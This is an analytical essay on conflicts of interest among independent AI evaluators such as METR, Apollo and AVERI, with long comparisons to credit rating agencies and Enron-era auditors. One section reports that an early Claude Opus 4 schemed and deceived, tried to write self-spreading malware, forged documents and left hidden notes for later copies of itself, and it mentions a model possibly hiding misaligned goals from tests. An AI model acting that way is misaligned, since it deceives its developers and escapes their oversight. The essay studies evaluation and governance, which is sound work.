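Apollo is also building a tool for monitoring AI agents and wants its first customers to include companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. Apollo could therefore be evaluating a developer it hopes to sell to. It might treat that developer gently to win the sale, but its product also becomes more attractive if its researchers find that agents scheme. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which incentive was stronger.

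AVERI accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies, which METR's rules would forbid. It had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage presents the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability: "These are people who know where the bodies are buried." He may well be right about their motives, but people who work at a developer often own shares in it, and AVERI helps to write audit standards that could lower the value of those shares if they are demanding.

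Another AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI. Brundage expects insurers to make independent evaluations a condition of cover, so the company would benefit if AVERI made auditing more common. Neither gift shows that donors influence AVERI's views, and Brundage wanted outside audits before he had these donors. AVERI should still disclose how much each group gave, because a few small donations from developers' staff would matter far less than donations that made up a large share of its budget.

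### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators wrote it largely for themselves, with help from AVERI staff. METR's *Careers* lists AEF-1 among the standards METR contributed to.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings, and state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. It records its answers in a checklist that readers can see.

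In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set out further conditions on access and transparency for evaluators who work inside a developer. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, has more than 100 signatories and calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and publish their methods, findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work. It also says that frontier developers should not own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Apollo would have trouble meeting that last condition if it sold its monitoring tool to OpenAI on any scale.

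Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. The checklist asks about people who "simultaneously work" for a developer, and so leaves out people who have just left one or may soon join one. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. He gives three examples:

- One person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
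- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o by Transluce, another outside evaluator.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. His previous job did not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

The job talks are the most troubling of these. Someone who hopes to work for Anthropic has a personal reason to please it, and METR's refusal of company money doesn't remove that reason. In METR's favour, Bak-Coleman found the talks in METR's own disclosures, which told readers more than the standard required. Still, taking the person off the assessment would have been better.

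The independence of former employees is harder to judge. They may feel loyal to their old company or still own its shares, but they may also have left because they distrusted it. They know where to look for problems, and the field has too few experienced people to exclude them all. A sensible rule would keep them off evaluations of their former employer for a year or two, while letting them evaluate other developers. METR could assign people this way now, since it works with several companies.

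There is more agreement about shares. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and Apollo's recusal rule has much the same effect. An evaluator with $500,000 of a developer's stock would have an incentive to report favorably, because she would lose $10,000 if her report lowered the price by 2%.

An assessor's judgement can also be distorted if a rival of the company it assesses owns shares in it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which Mowshowitz (2026) called good picks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of AI models and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Two American heart associations are stricter about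 the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so a similar limit on Goodfire would probably be enough.

### Friends, funders and shared ideas

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this statement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and praises METR's candour, but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under accountants' rules, which would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she audits.

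A rule that made the whole of METR give up work because of close relationships would go too far. A rule covering only the individuals involved would deal with those relationships and let METR keep the work. It would not deal with the milder pressure of sharing a building and a social circle with people whose work one criticises. Most evaluators feel some of this pressure, and those from outside the San Francisco area or from a different profession would probably feel less.

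Shared funding is a less direct link between evaluators and AI companies. Bak-Coleman describes a field in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. METR's supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston has given to both METR and AVERI, and his investment fund, SAIF, has invested in Apollo.

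Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the bodies that examined those companies. The comparison is fair as a point about appearance, since many people would trust such a body less, but it is weaker as evidence of actual bias. Tallinn has warned about dangerous AI for years, and a donor who pays METR to look for danger is unlikely to complain when METR finds it. METR could make the question easier to settle by listing how much each supporter gave, so outsiders could see whether it depends on a few of them.

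Curi reported that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. These critics suspect that the evaluators are too ready to see danger. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer who shares the worry about extinction, makes the opposite complaint, that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. Both complaints concern intellectual independence, so financial rules would not resolve them. The Forum proposes that developers use several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements, which would do more to address both complaints.

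METR also has an intellectual conflict of interest, because it helped to propose the safety frameworks that most major developers have adopted. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because people tend to be generous when they check their own work. An evaluator in this position might examine whether OpenAI followed its framework and never ask whether such frameworks do much good. METR's record on this point is encouraging. In January 2025, its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before release, METR's best-known activity, was not an adequate way to manage risk. It is harder to find an equally blunt METR critique of safety frameworks themselves.

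### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The most damaging case of late disclosure so far involved a test rather than an audit. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

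OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted it was a mistake not to have told them. The contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the time of o3's launch, and he thought Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors earlier.

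None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version and may have given it more computing time. The secrecy still denied contributors the chance to refuse, and people who read the 25% figure on the day it was announced could not take into account that the company reporting it had paid for the test and seen many of the answers. Epoch's financial conflict might have been manageable if Epoch had not also signed away the right to disclose it.

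### Does disclosure cure a conflict?

Earlier disclosure would clearly have been better in that case, and AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, but experiments suggest that disclosure can also backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another volunteer who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. In one version, guessers learned that their adviser gained from a high guess.

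| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for an accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| Paid for a high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Paid for a high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Guessers were more sceptical after disclosure, guessing about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 when they didn't know of the conflict. But the advisers had raised their advice by about $4, which more than made up for the extra scepticism. Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate because the guesser had been warned.

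*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who heard about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when they could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it.

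A review of a frontier model is very different from a game with coins. Evaluators publish repeatedly and have reputations to protect, and their readers can make up their minds in private, so there is no strong reason to expect METR to exaggerate because it has disclosed a conflict. The guessers' difficulty in choosing a discount seems more likely to carry over. A reader who learns that one of METR's assessors was discussing a job with Anthropic cannot tell from the disclosure how much less to trust the result.

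The 2014 result suggests that disclosure is most useful before the work begins, when an evaluator can still refuse a contract or replace a team member. METR's stated policy is, rightly, to reduce conflicts where possible and then disclose those that remain. AEF-1 would be stronger if it named some conflicts that disclosure alone could not excuse, such as owning shares in the developer or being in job talks with it.

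### When evaluators publish bad news

Evaluators sometimes publish findings that developers dislike, and conflicts of interest would matter less if they did so regularly. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were less dramatic, but in March 2026 METR marked itself "uncertain" about whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

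These cases show that evaluators do not simply approve whatever they see. The Opus 4 case is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. Anthropic itself published Apollo's advice in the model's system card, and said it had since largely fixed the model's tendency to obey harmful instructions. By then the warning applied to a version that nobody would release, and publishing it made Anthropic look open. Public advice from an evaluator against a model that the developer was about to sell would be a much harder test of the evaluator's independence.

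Published criticism also cannot show how much criticism went unpublished. If one evaluator makes three serious findings and publishes them all, and another makes ten and publishes three, counting their critical reports won't reveal which one withheld findings.

Buck says that Redwood Research depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Such an organisation has less reason to hold findings back, although it may also see less. For evaluators that do need access, a public record of every engagement from start to end would show outsiders some of what they cannot see now. Anthropic allowed METR to say throughout the March review that it was under way. If Anthropic had then used its veto, outsiders would not have learned METR's findings, but they would have known that a review had started and was never published.

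## Credit rating agencies: when the rated party pays

For half a century, borrowers have paid credit rating agencies to rate their debt, and economists have measured some of the effects. A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and how much its lenders would recover if it didn't. Most ratings concern bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted. Ratings of BBB or better are called "investment grade". Three agencies dominate the business: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

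Credit ratings affect how much interest borrowers pay. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) reports that when Moody's and S&P downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1991, the carmaker's interest costs rose by $38 million a year. Issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds, therefore want high ratings, while investors deciding whether to buy those bonds want accurate ones.

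### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

John Moody began rating railway bonds in 1909, and for decades the agencies charged the investors who used their ratings. This investor-pays arrangement worked only if subscribers kept the ratings to themselves. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an earlier observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let subscribers pass the ratings on to people who hadn't paid.

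Under the issuer-pays model, an agency can give its ratings to everyone and still earn revenue. In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, so the fee on a $500 million bond could reach $212,500. The agencies considered a company's confidential material only if the company paid for its rating, so paid ratings could also draw on more information.

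### How regulators made ratings compulsory

American regulators have written ratings into their rules since the 1930s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially recognised agencies. How much capital banks and insurers had to hold then depended on how these agencies rated the bonds they held, and some investors could buy only investment-grade debt.

Partnoy calls the power this gave the agencies a "regulatory licence", and explains it with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, shoppers rely on the company's grades only because they have proved accurate, and would stop paying for them if they became unreliable. Then the government decides that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal, which only a few approved graders may award. Sellers now need the seal whether or not anyone trusts it, and the approved graders can charge more because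 competitors cannot easily enter the market.

Partnoy thought this had already happened to bonds. Ratings had become more important since the mid-1970s even though, in his view, they had become less informative. He wanted regulators to replace ratings in their rules with credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand for holding a risky bond. White (2010), in *Markets*, also blames the rules, arguing that regulators outsourced their judgement to the agencies and so virtually guaranteed that the agencies' mistakes would do serious damage. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that without the rules, reputation would keep ratings sound.

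When ratings are compulsory, an agency can be wrong and keep its customers, but that does not explain why its errors would favour issuers. Economists have proposed two explanations, only one of which requires the agency to be biased.

### The arithmetic of opinion shopping

An issuer can obtain a flattering rating even if every agency is honest, by asking several agencies for a rating and publishing only the best. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp modelled this practice, known as opinion shopping or ratings shopping.

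Suppose each agency's rating equals the bond's true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If two agencies produce ratings X and Y, the higher one equals their average plus half the gap between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The average of the two ratings is correct in the long run, so any bias comes from the second term. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the average gap between the ratings is 2σ/√π. The bias is half of that, σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. It grows with the number of agencies, but each additional agency increases it by less.

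| Honest ratings obtained | Average upward bias if the issuer publishes only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |

The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If σ is a tenth of a notch (one step on the rating scale, such as A to A+), the better of two ratings overstates the bond's quality by about a twentieth of a notch, which is hardly worth a second fee. If σ is two notches, the overstatement is more than one notch. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without obvious trouble. Shopping for ratings became worthwhile when issuers began selling complex securities that were much harder to value.

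Agencies that use similar models will make similar errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias from choosing the better of two ratings falls from 0.56σ to 0.40σ, but the second rating is also less useful as a check on the first.

Investors could correct for ratings shopping if they knew how many agencies the issuer had approached. An investor who knew that a published rating was the best of three could subtract 0.85σ from it. But before 2010, an American issuer could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep an unwelcome rating secret.

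### When an agency shades its own rating

The other mechanism is rating inflation, in which the agency itself gives a better rating than its analysis supports to win or keep the client. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models an agency that gains a fee if it calls a bad investment good, but loses future business if investors catch it. Some investors in the model understand this conflict of interest, and others take ratings at face value.

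An agency's incentive to inflate ratings can change with the economy. In an invented example, inflating a rating earns an agency a $500,000 fee but puts $20 million of business at risk. In a recession, when many borrowers default, a false rating has a 5% chance of being discovered, so the expected loss is $1 million and the agency does better to rate honestly. In a boom, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is $200,000, which is less than the fee, so the agency profits by inflating the rating. Bolton and colleagues also expect more investors to be trusting in a boom, which makes inflating ratings even more profitable.

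They found that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because an issuer can shop for the more favorable rating. The fee arrangement made this worse, since an agency was typically paid only if the issuer accepted the rating and the agency published it.

Agencies answered such criticism by pointing to their reputations. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this defence with a model of an agency that cares about its future business. Reputation kept the agency honest only if enough of its income came from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency was sometimes too lenient, and it always inflated ratings when its reputation was good enough, because a trusted agency can inflate more ratings before investors start to doubt it.

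The number of clients also affects how well reputation restrains rating agencies. In slides published by Competition Policy International, Lawrence White argues that issuer-pays caused little trouble before 2000 because agencies cared about their long-run reputations and there were thousands of issuers, so losing one mattered little. The mortgage market was far more concentrated. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC finding that, in a sample of subprime mortgage securities, twelve of the banks that arranged the deals accounted for 80% of the business.

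### Did the change of payer raise ratings?

The best natural experiment on who pays comes from the years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the change.

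The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. This pattern is harder to explain without the conflict of interest than the average rise is.

The comparison doesn't show which agency was right before 1974, though, and S&P may have been too strict. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this reading. It found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid agencies. One plausible reason is that paying issuers also shared confidential information. Charging issuers may therefore have made ratings both more generous and better informed.

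### Did competition make ratings worse?

Politicians and regulators often called for more competition among rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn studied the effects of competition from Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch's growth varied widely between industries, they could compare the older agencies' ratings in industries where Fitch was strong with their ratings in industries where it was weak.

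Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch was stronger, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one calculation, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade in industries where Fitch was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch was strong.

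Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. Opinion shopping was an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all publicly issued, taxable American corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer asked. Becker and Milbourn also checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where defaults were harder to predict. It apparently had not, because companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown.

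Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The effect of competition on ordinary corporate ratings is therefore unsettled.

### Mortgage securities and the crisis

The agencies' worst failure involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. The top tranche receives its money first, and the bottom one absorbs the first losses.

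Suppose a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) holds 100 loans of $1 million each, where every loan has a 5% chance of defaulting and a defaulted loan pays nothing. The top tranche covers $80 million, so it loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, this will practically never happen. If either all the loans default or none do, because a fall in house prices would ruin every borrower, the tranche has a 5% chance of losing everything. An analyst who underestimates the correlation between loans can therefore give a risky tranche an AAA rating in good faith.

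*The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that agencies lowered more than 11,000 AAA ratings of complex securities in 2007 and 2008. Mistakes about correlation and house prices could explain many of these downgrades. But in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) found that one leading agency had also departed from its own model, usually in the issuer's favour.

They studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and compared the share of each that would have been rated AAA under the agency's model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. In the paper's 2009 draft, the actual share was on average 12.1 percentage points larger, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. For the fifth of CDOs with the worst model results, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the deal, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. The deals with the best model results received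 almost no adjustment.

Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by factors that could justify overruling the model, such as the manager's experience or protections like insurance. The CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, one category lower. With both problems combined, the average AAA tranche had the protection expected of BBB.

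None of this proves that analysts wanted to please clients. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) provides better evidence by comparing two departments of a single agency. The department that rated new deals used more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals, and CDOs that benefited from the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Because both departments belonged to the same agency, a general lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the difference, but their financial incentives did differ.

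Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, asked whether shopping or inflation fitted the record better. Moody's and S&P disagreed considerably about the risks of 716 CDOs, and their estimates of default correlation differed by 57.2% on average. Yet in a larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated, 96.3% of the money that got AAA from either agency got it from both. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche ten percent larger than S&P's model did, S&P allowed one about seven percent larger than its own model supported. Moody's also moved towards S&P, by about half as much.

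Tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often than those with one. *The Credit Rating Crisis* had found that tranches rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded, but its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. If issuers had merely shopped among honest agencies, tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, so rating inflation seems to have mattered more than shopping in this market, though it depended on the threat of shopping. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, testified that he was able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and that the banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings anyway.

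### How much was payment to blame?

Some of the agencies' errors had little to do with fees. Moody's found a mistake in the model it used to rate eleven complicated debt products. Correcting it would have lowered their ratings from AAA to the AA range. Agencies also had no duty to check the loans behind mortgage securities. When one agency reviewed 45 loan files, it found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost all of them.

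Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model on the ground that lower-rated products defaulted more often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. This means the agencies ranked the risks in the right order, which would satisfy an investor who only wanted to compare two bonds. The ranking is much less useful to a regulator who lets a bank hold less capital because a bond is AAA. The regulator needs AAA to mean the same level of risk each year, and a general rise in ratings can leave the ranking intact while the bank becomes less safe.

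Bad models probably caused much of the damage, since even an agency that took no money from issuers would have been badly wrong if it had made the same assumptions about house prices. Bad models explain less well why the adjustments ran mostly in one direction and why departments differed. No study has established precisely how much of the damage came from the models and how much from the issuer-pays arrangement.

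### Reform after 2008

In June 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three large agencies to change how they charged for rating mortgage securities, so that issuers would pay in advance, whatever the rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues proposed combining advance payment with compulsory disclosure of every rating. They also warned that an agency that has already been paid has less reason to investigate thoroughly.

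Congress acted more broadly in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Langenbucher lists its main changes as more SEC supervision, stronger internal controls, rules on conflicts of interest, and published statistics on how ratings had performed. Congress also made it easier to begin a fraud claim against a rating agency, though this proved of limited use. It also told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules, much as Partnoy had recommended eleven years earlier.

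In 2009, the EU began requiring agencies to register and disclose their methods. Later amendments required issuers to change agencies periodically in certain cases and made agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct. EU law also discourages "sole or mechanistic reliance" on ratings.

The most direct challenge to the issuer-pays model failed. In 2010 the Senate approved a plan under which a public board, not the issuer, would choose the agency for a complex security's first rating. The final law instead ordered the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and did not adopt the plan. Demos, an American think tank, had called ending issuers' choice of rater "the first imperative of reform".

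The issuer-pays model has survived partly because the alternatives also have problems. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, found that investor-pays is efficient if the agency can stop people from using ratings without paying, but produces too few ratings if it cannot. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that investor-paid ratings are also likely to be biased towards the positions that clients already hold. In a 2007 memorandum, Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, observed that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors didn't want downgrades (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*).

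### How far the comparison with AI evaluators holds

Frontier AI evaluators have few potential clients, which makes their market more like the one for rating mortgage securities than the one for rating ordinary corporate bonds. An agency with a thousand equal clients loses 0.1% of its business if one leaves, while an evaluator with five equal clients loses 20%. Developers release models every few months, so an evaluator nearly always has a next engagement to consider.

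What the evaluator would lose depends on its funding. METR would lose only access. Apollo Research charges developers, so it could lose income too, though it refuses the outcome-dependent fees that rating agencies used to earn. Mathis and colleagues' result suggests that a paid evaluator is more likely to stay honest if much of its income comes from work outside frontier AI.

Selective publication is a more immediate problem. Suppose an honest evaluator has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. A developer that hires three such evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publishes only the most favorable result has a 49% chance of getting a pass. There are currently too few evaluators for developers to do much of this, but it will become easier as new audit laws attract more firms. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement that would prevent it, and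 they urge research into other ways of paying auditors.

A developer can also select among results from a single evaluator. METR published all three of its very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer choosing which to publish would have had an obvious reason to release only the lowest. Companies could also withdraw from METR's Frontier Risk Report without explanation, much as issuers could pay to keep a rating unpublished.

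Moody's and S&P limited ratings shopping in the corporate bond market by rating bonds uninvited, which they could do because companies published detailed accounts. They could not do this for CDOs, because issuers could withhold the necessary information. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because they can test a public model uninvited but need the developer's help to judge its internal agents or safeguards. Laws that required developers to publish more about those agents and safeguards would therefore make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor, even if developers still chose and paid their auditors.

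AI evaluations are harder to check against outcomes than credit ratings are. Economists could show that agencies had inflated ratings by comparing them with later defaults across thousands of securities, though this feedback was slow because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they fall due. Catastrophes caused by AI would, one hopes, be far too rare to compare evaluators' records this way. Outsiders could still check smaller predictions, such as whether a model's safeguards held up after release, and evaluators should make more of them.

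AI evaluators also don't yet award a single grade. METR's reviews mix agreement and criticism in a way that is hard to reduce to a letter grade. The lack of a single grade prevents some of the harm that credit ratings did, though a developer can still quote only the favourable parts of a review. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) could be misread as grades. A developer might advertise an AAL-2 audit as though the number measured its safety, but even a very thorough audit could conclude that a company is dangerous.

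AI evaluation differs most from credit ratings in how far regulation relies on it, and this is also where lawmakers still have the most freedom. No developer currently needs METR's approval to release a model, so METR has no regulatory licence to sell. A law that only required an audit and publication of its findings would guarantee auditors some business, but a favourable result would bring the developer little legal benefit. If a certificate also protected the developer from lawsuits or made it eligible for government contracts, developers would gain much more from a lenient auditor. Restricting the work to a few approved auditors might improve their competence, but it would also give them some of the market power that the rating agencies had.

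## Financial auditors: what reform changed after Enron

Listed companies pay their auditors, just as bond issuers pay rating agencies, but auditors work under much stricter rules than rating agencies did before 2008. In the United States, many of those rules followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001.

### What an audit certifies

American securities law requires a listed company to hire an independent auditor to check its annual accounts. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) govern how the company draws up the accounts. A separate set of auditing standards governs how the auditor checks them, and the terms in those standards have carefully defined technical meanings, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). A satisfied auditor signs an "unqualified" opinion that the accounts "fairly present" the company's financial position. Investors rely on that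 opinion when they buy shares, as do banks when they lend.

A clean audit opinion doesn't mean the company is well run or a good investment. Auditors also test only samples of the company's transactions, so the opinion cannot rule out fraud.

A company can follow the accounting rules and still mislead people. An American appeals court held in 1969 that compliance with accounting principles is evidence of good faith but not conclusive proof, because the accounts as a whole must still present the company's position fairly. An AI developer could likewise keep every promise in its safety framework and remain dangerous, and an auditor who checked only those promises would miss the danger.

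### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, which was then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. Enron kept billions of dollars of business off its books, partly through partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. It declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen helped design some of the partnership deals that it then had to audit.

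Andersen's staff knew that Enron was a risky client. At a meeting in February 2001, they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided that they could manage the risks, according to documents that congressional investigators obtained (Fox News, 2015). The following month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron audit.

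Enron's audit committee, the directors responsible for overseeing the auditor, said it had known nothing about these tensions. It reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, rarely had contact with Andersen outside official meetings. None of the other members Senate investigators interviewed had ever contacted Andersen about Enron outside such a meeting. Jaedicke later told a senator that he had never known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, and said, "They would not last very long if they did that."

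In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, after its staff destroyed Enron documents when the firm knew that an SEC investigation was imminent. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* explains that the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. Legal experts told the New York Times that the ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. Andersen had stopped auditing public companies long before the ruling.

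Andersen may not have been an unusually bad auditor. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, examined how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After controlling for size, region, time and industry, they found no evidence that Andersen's record differed from that of other large audit firms. This strengthens the case for changing the rules, because Andersen's rivals worked under the same ones.

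Nobody has shown that the consulting fees caused Andersen's leniency. Without them, Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to protect.

### Why reputation might keep an auditor honest

DeAngelo (1981) made the standard economic version of the reputation argument for auditors in *Auditor size and audit quality*. She argued that a large firm has more to lose from leniency than a small one because it has more other clients who might leave.

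The argument can be put in numbers. Let s be one client's share of the auditor's business and p the chance that outsiders discover the leniency. If discovery would cost the auditor all its other clients, honesty pays when:

p × (1 − s) > s, or p > s / (1 − s)

| Auditor | Client's share of business (s) | Chance of discovery needed to keep the auditor honest |
|---|---|---|
| A large audit firm as a whole | 0.2% | 0.2% |
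| One local office of that firm | 8% | 8.7% |
| An auditor with five equal clients | 20% | 25% |

The shares in the first two rows come from *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), which used clients' sales as a rough guide to the audit fees they paid. It found that even the largest client made up less than 0.2% of a big firm's business, but an average client made up about 8% of the business of the local office that audited it. A partner in a local office may therefore want to keep a client whose loss would barely affect the firm as a whole.

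Reynolds and Francis then tested whether local offices were gentler with their biggest clients. They studied 6,747 American companies audited by 499 offices of the largest audit firms in 1996, and found that the offices were stricter with these clients. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or using up cash, an office's most important clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive another year. These clients also seemed to have less freedom to adjust their earnings through accounting estimates.

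Reynolds and Francis attributed this strictness to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation. A claim over a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the worldwide annual revenue of any of these audit firms.

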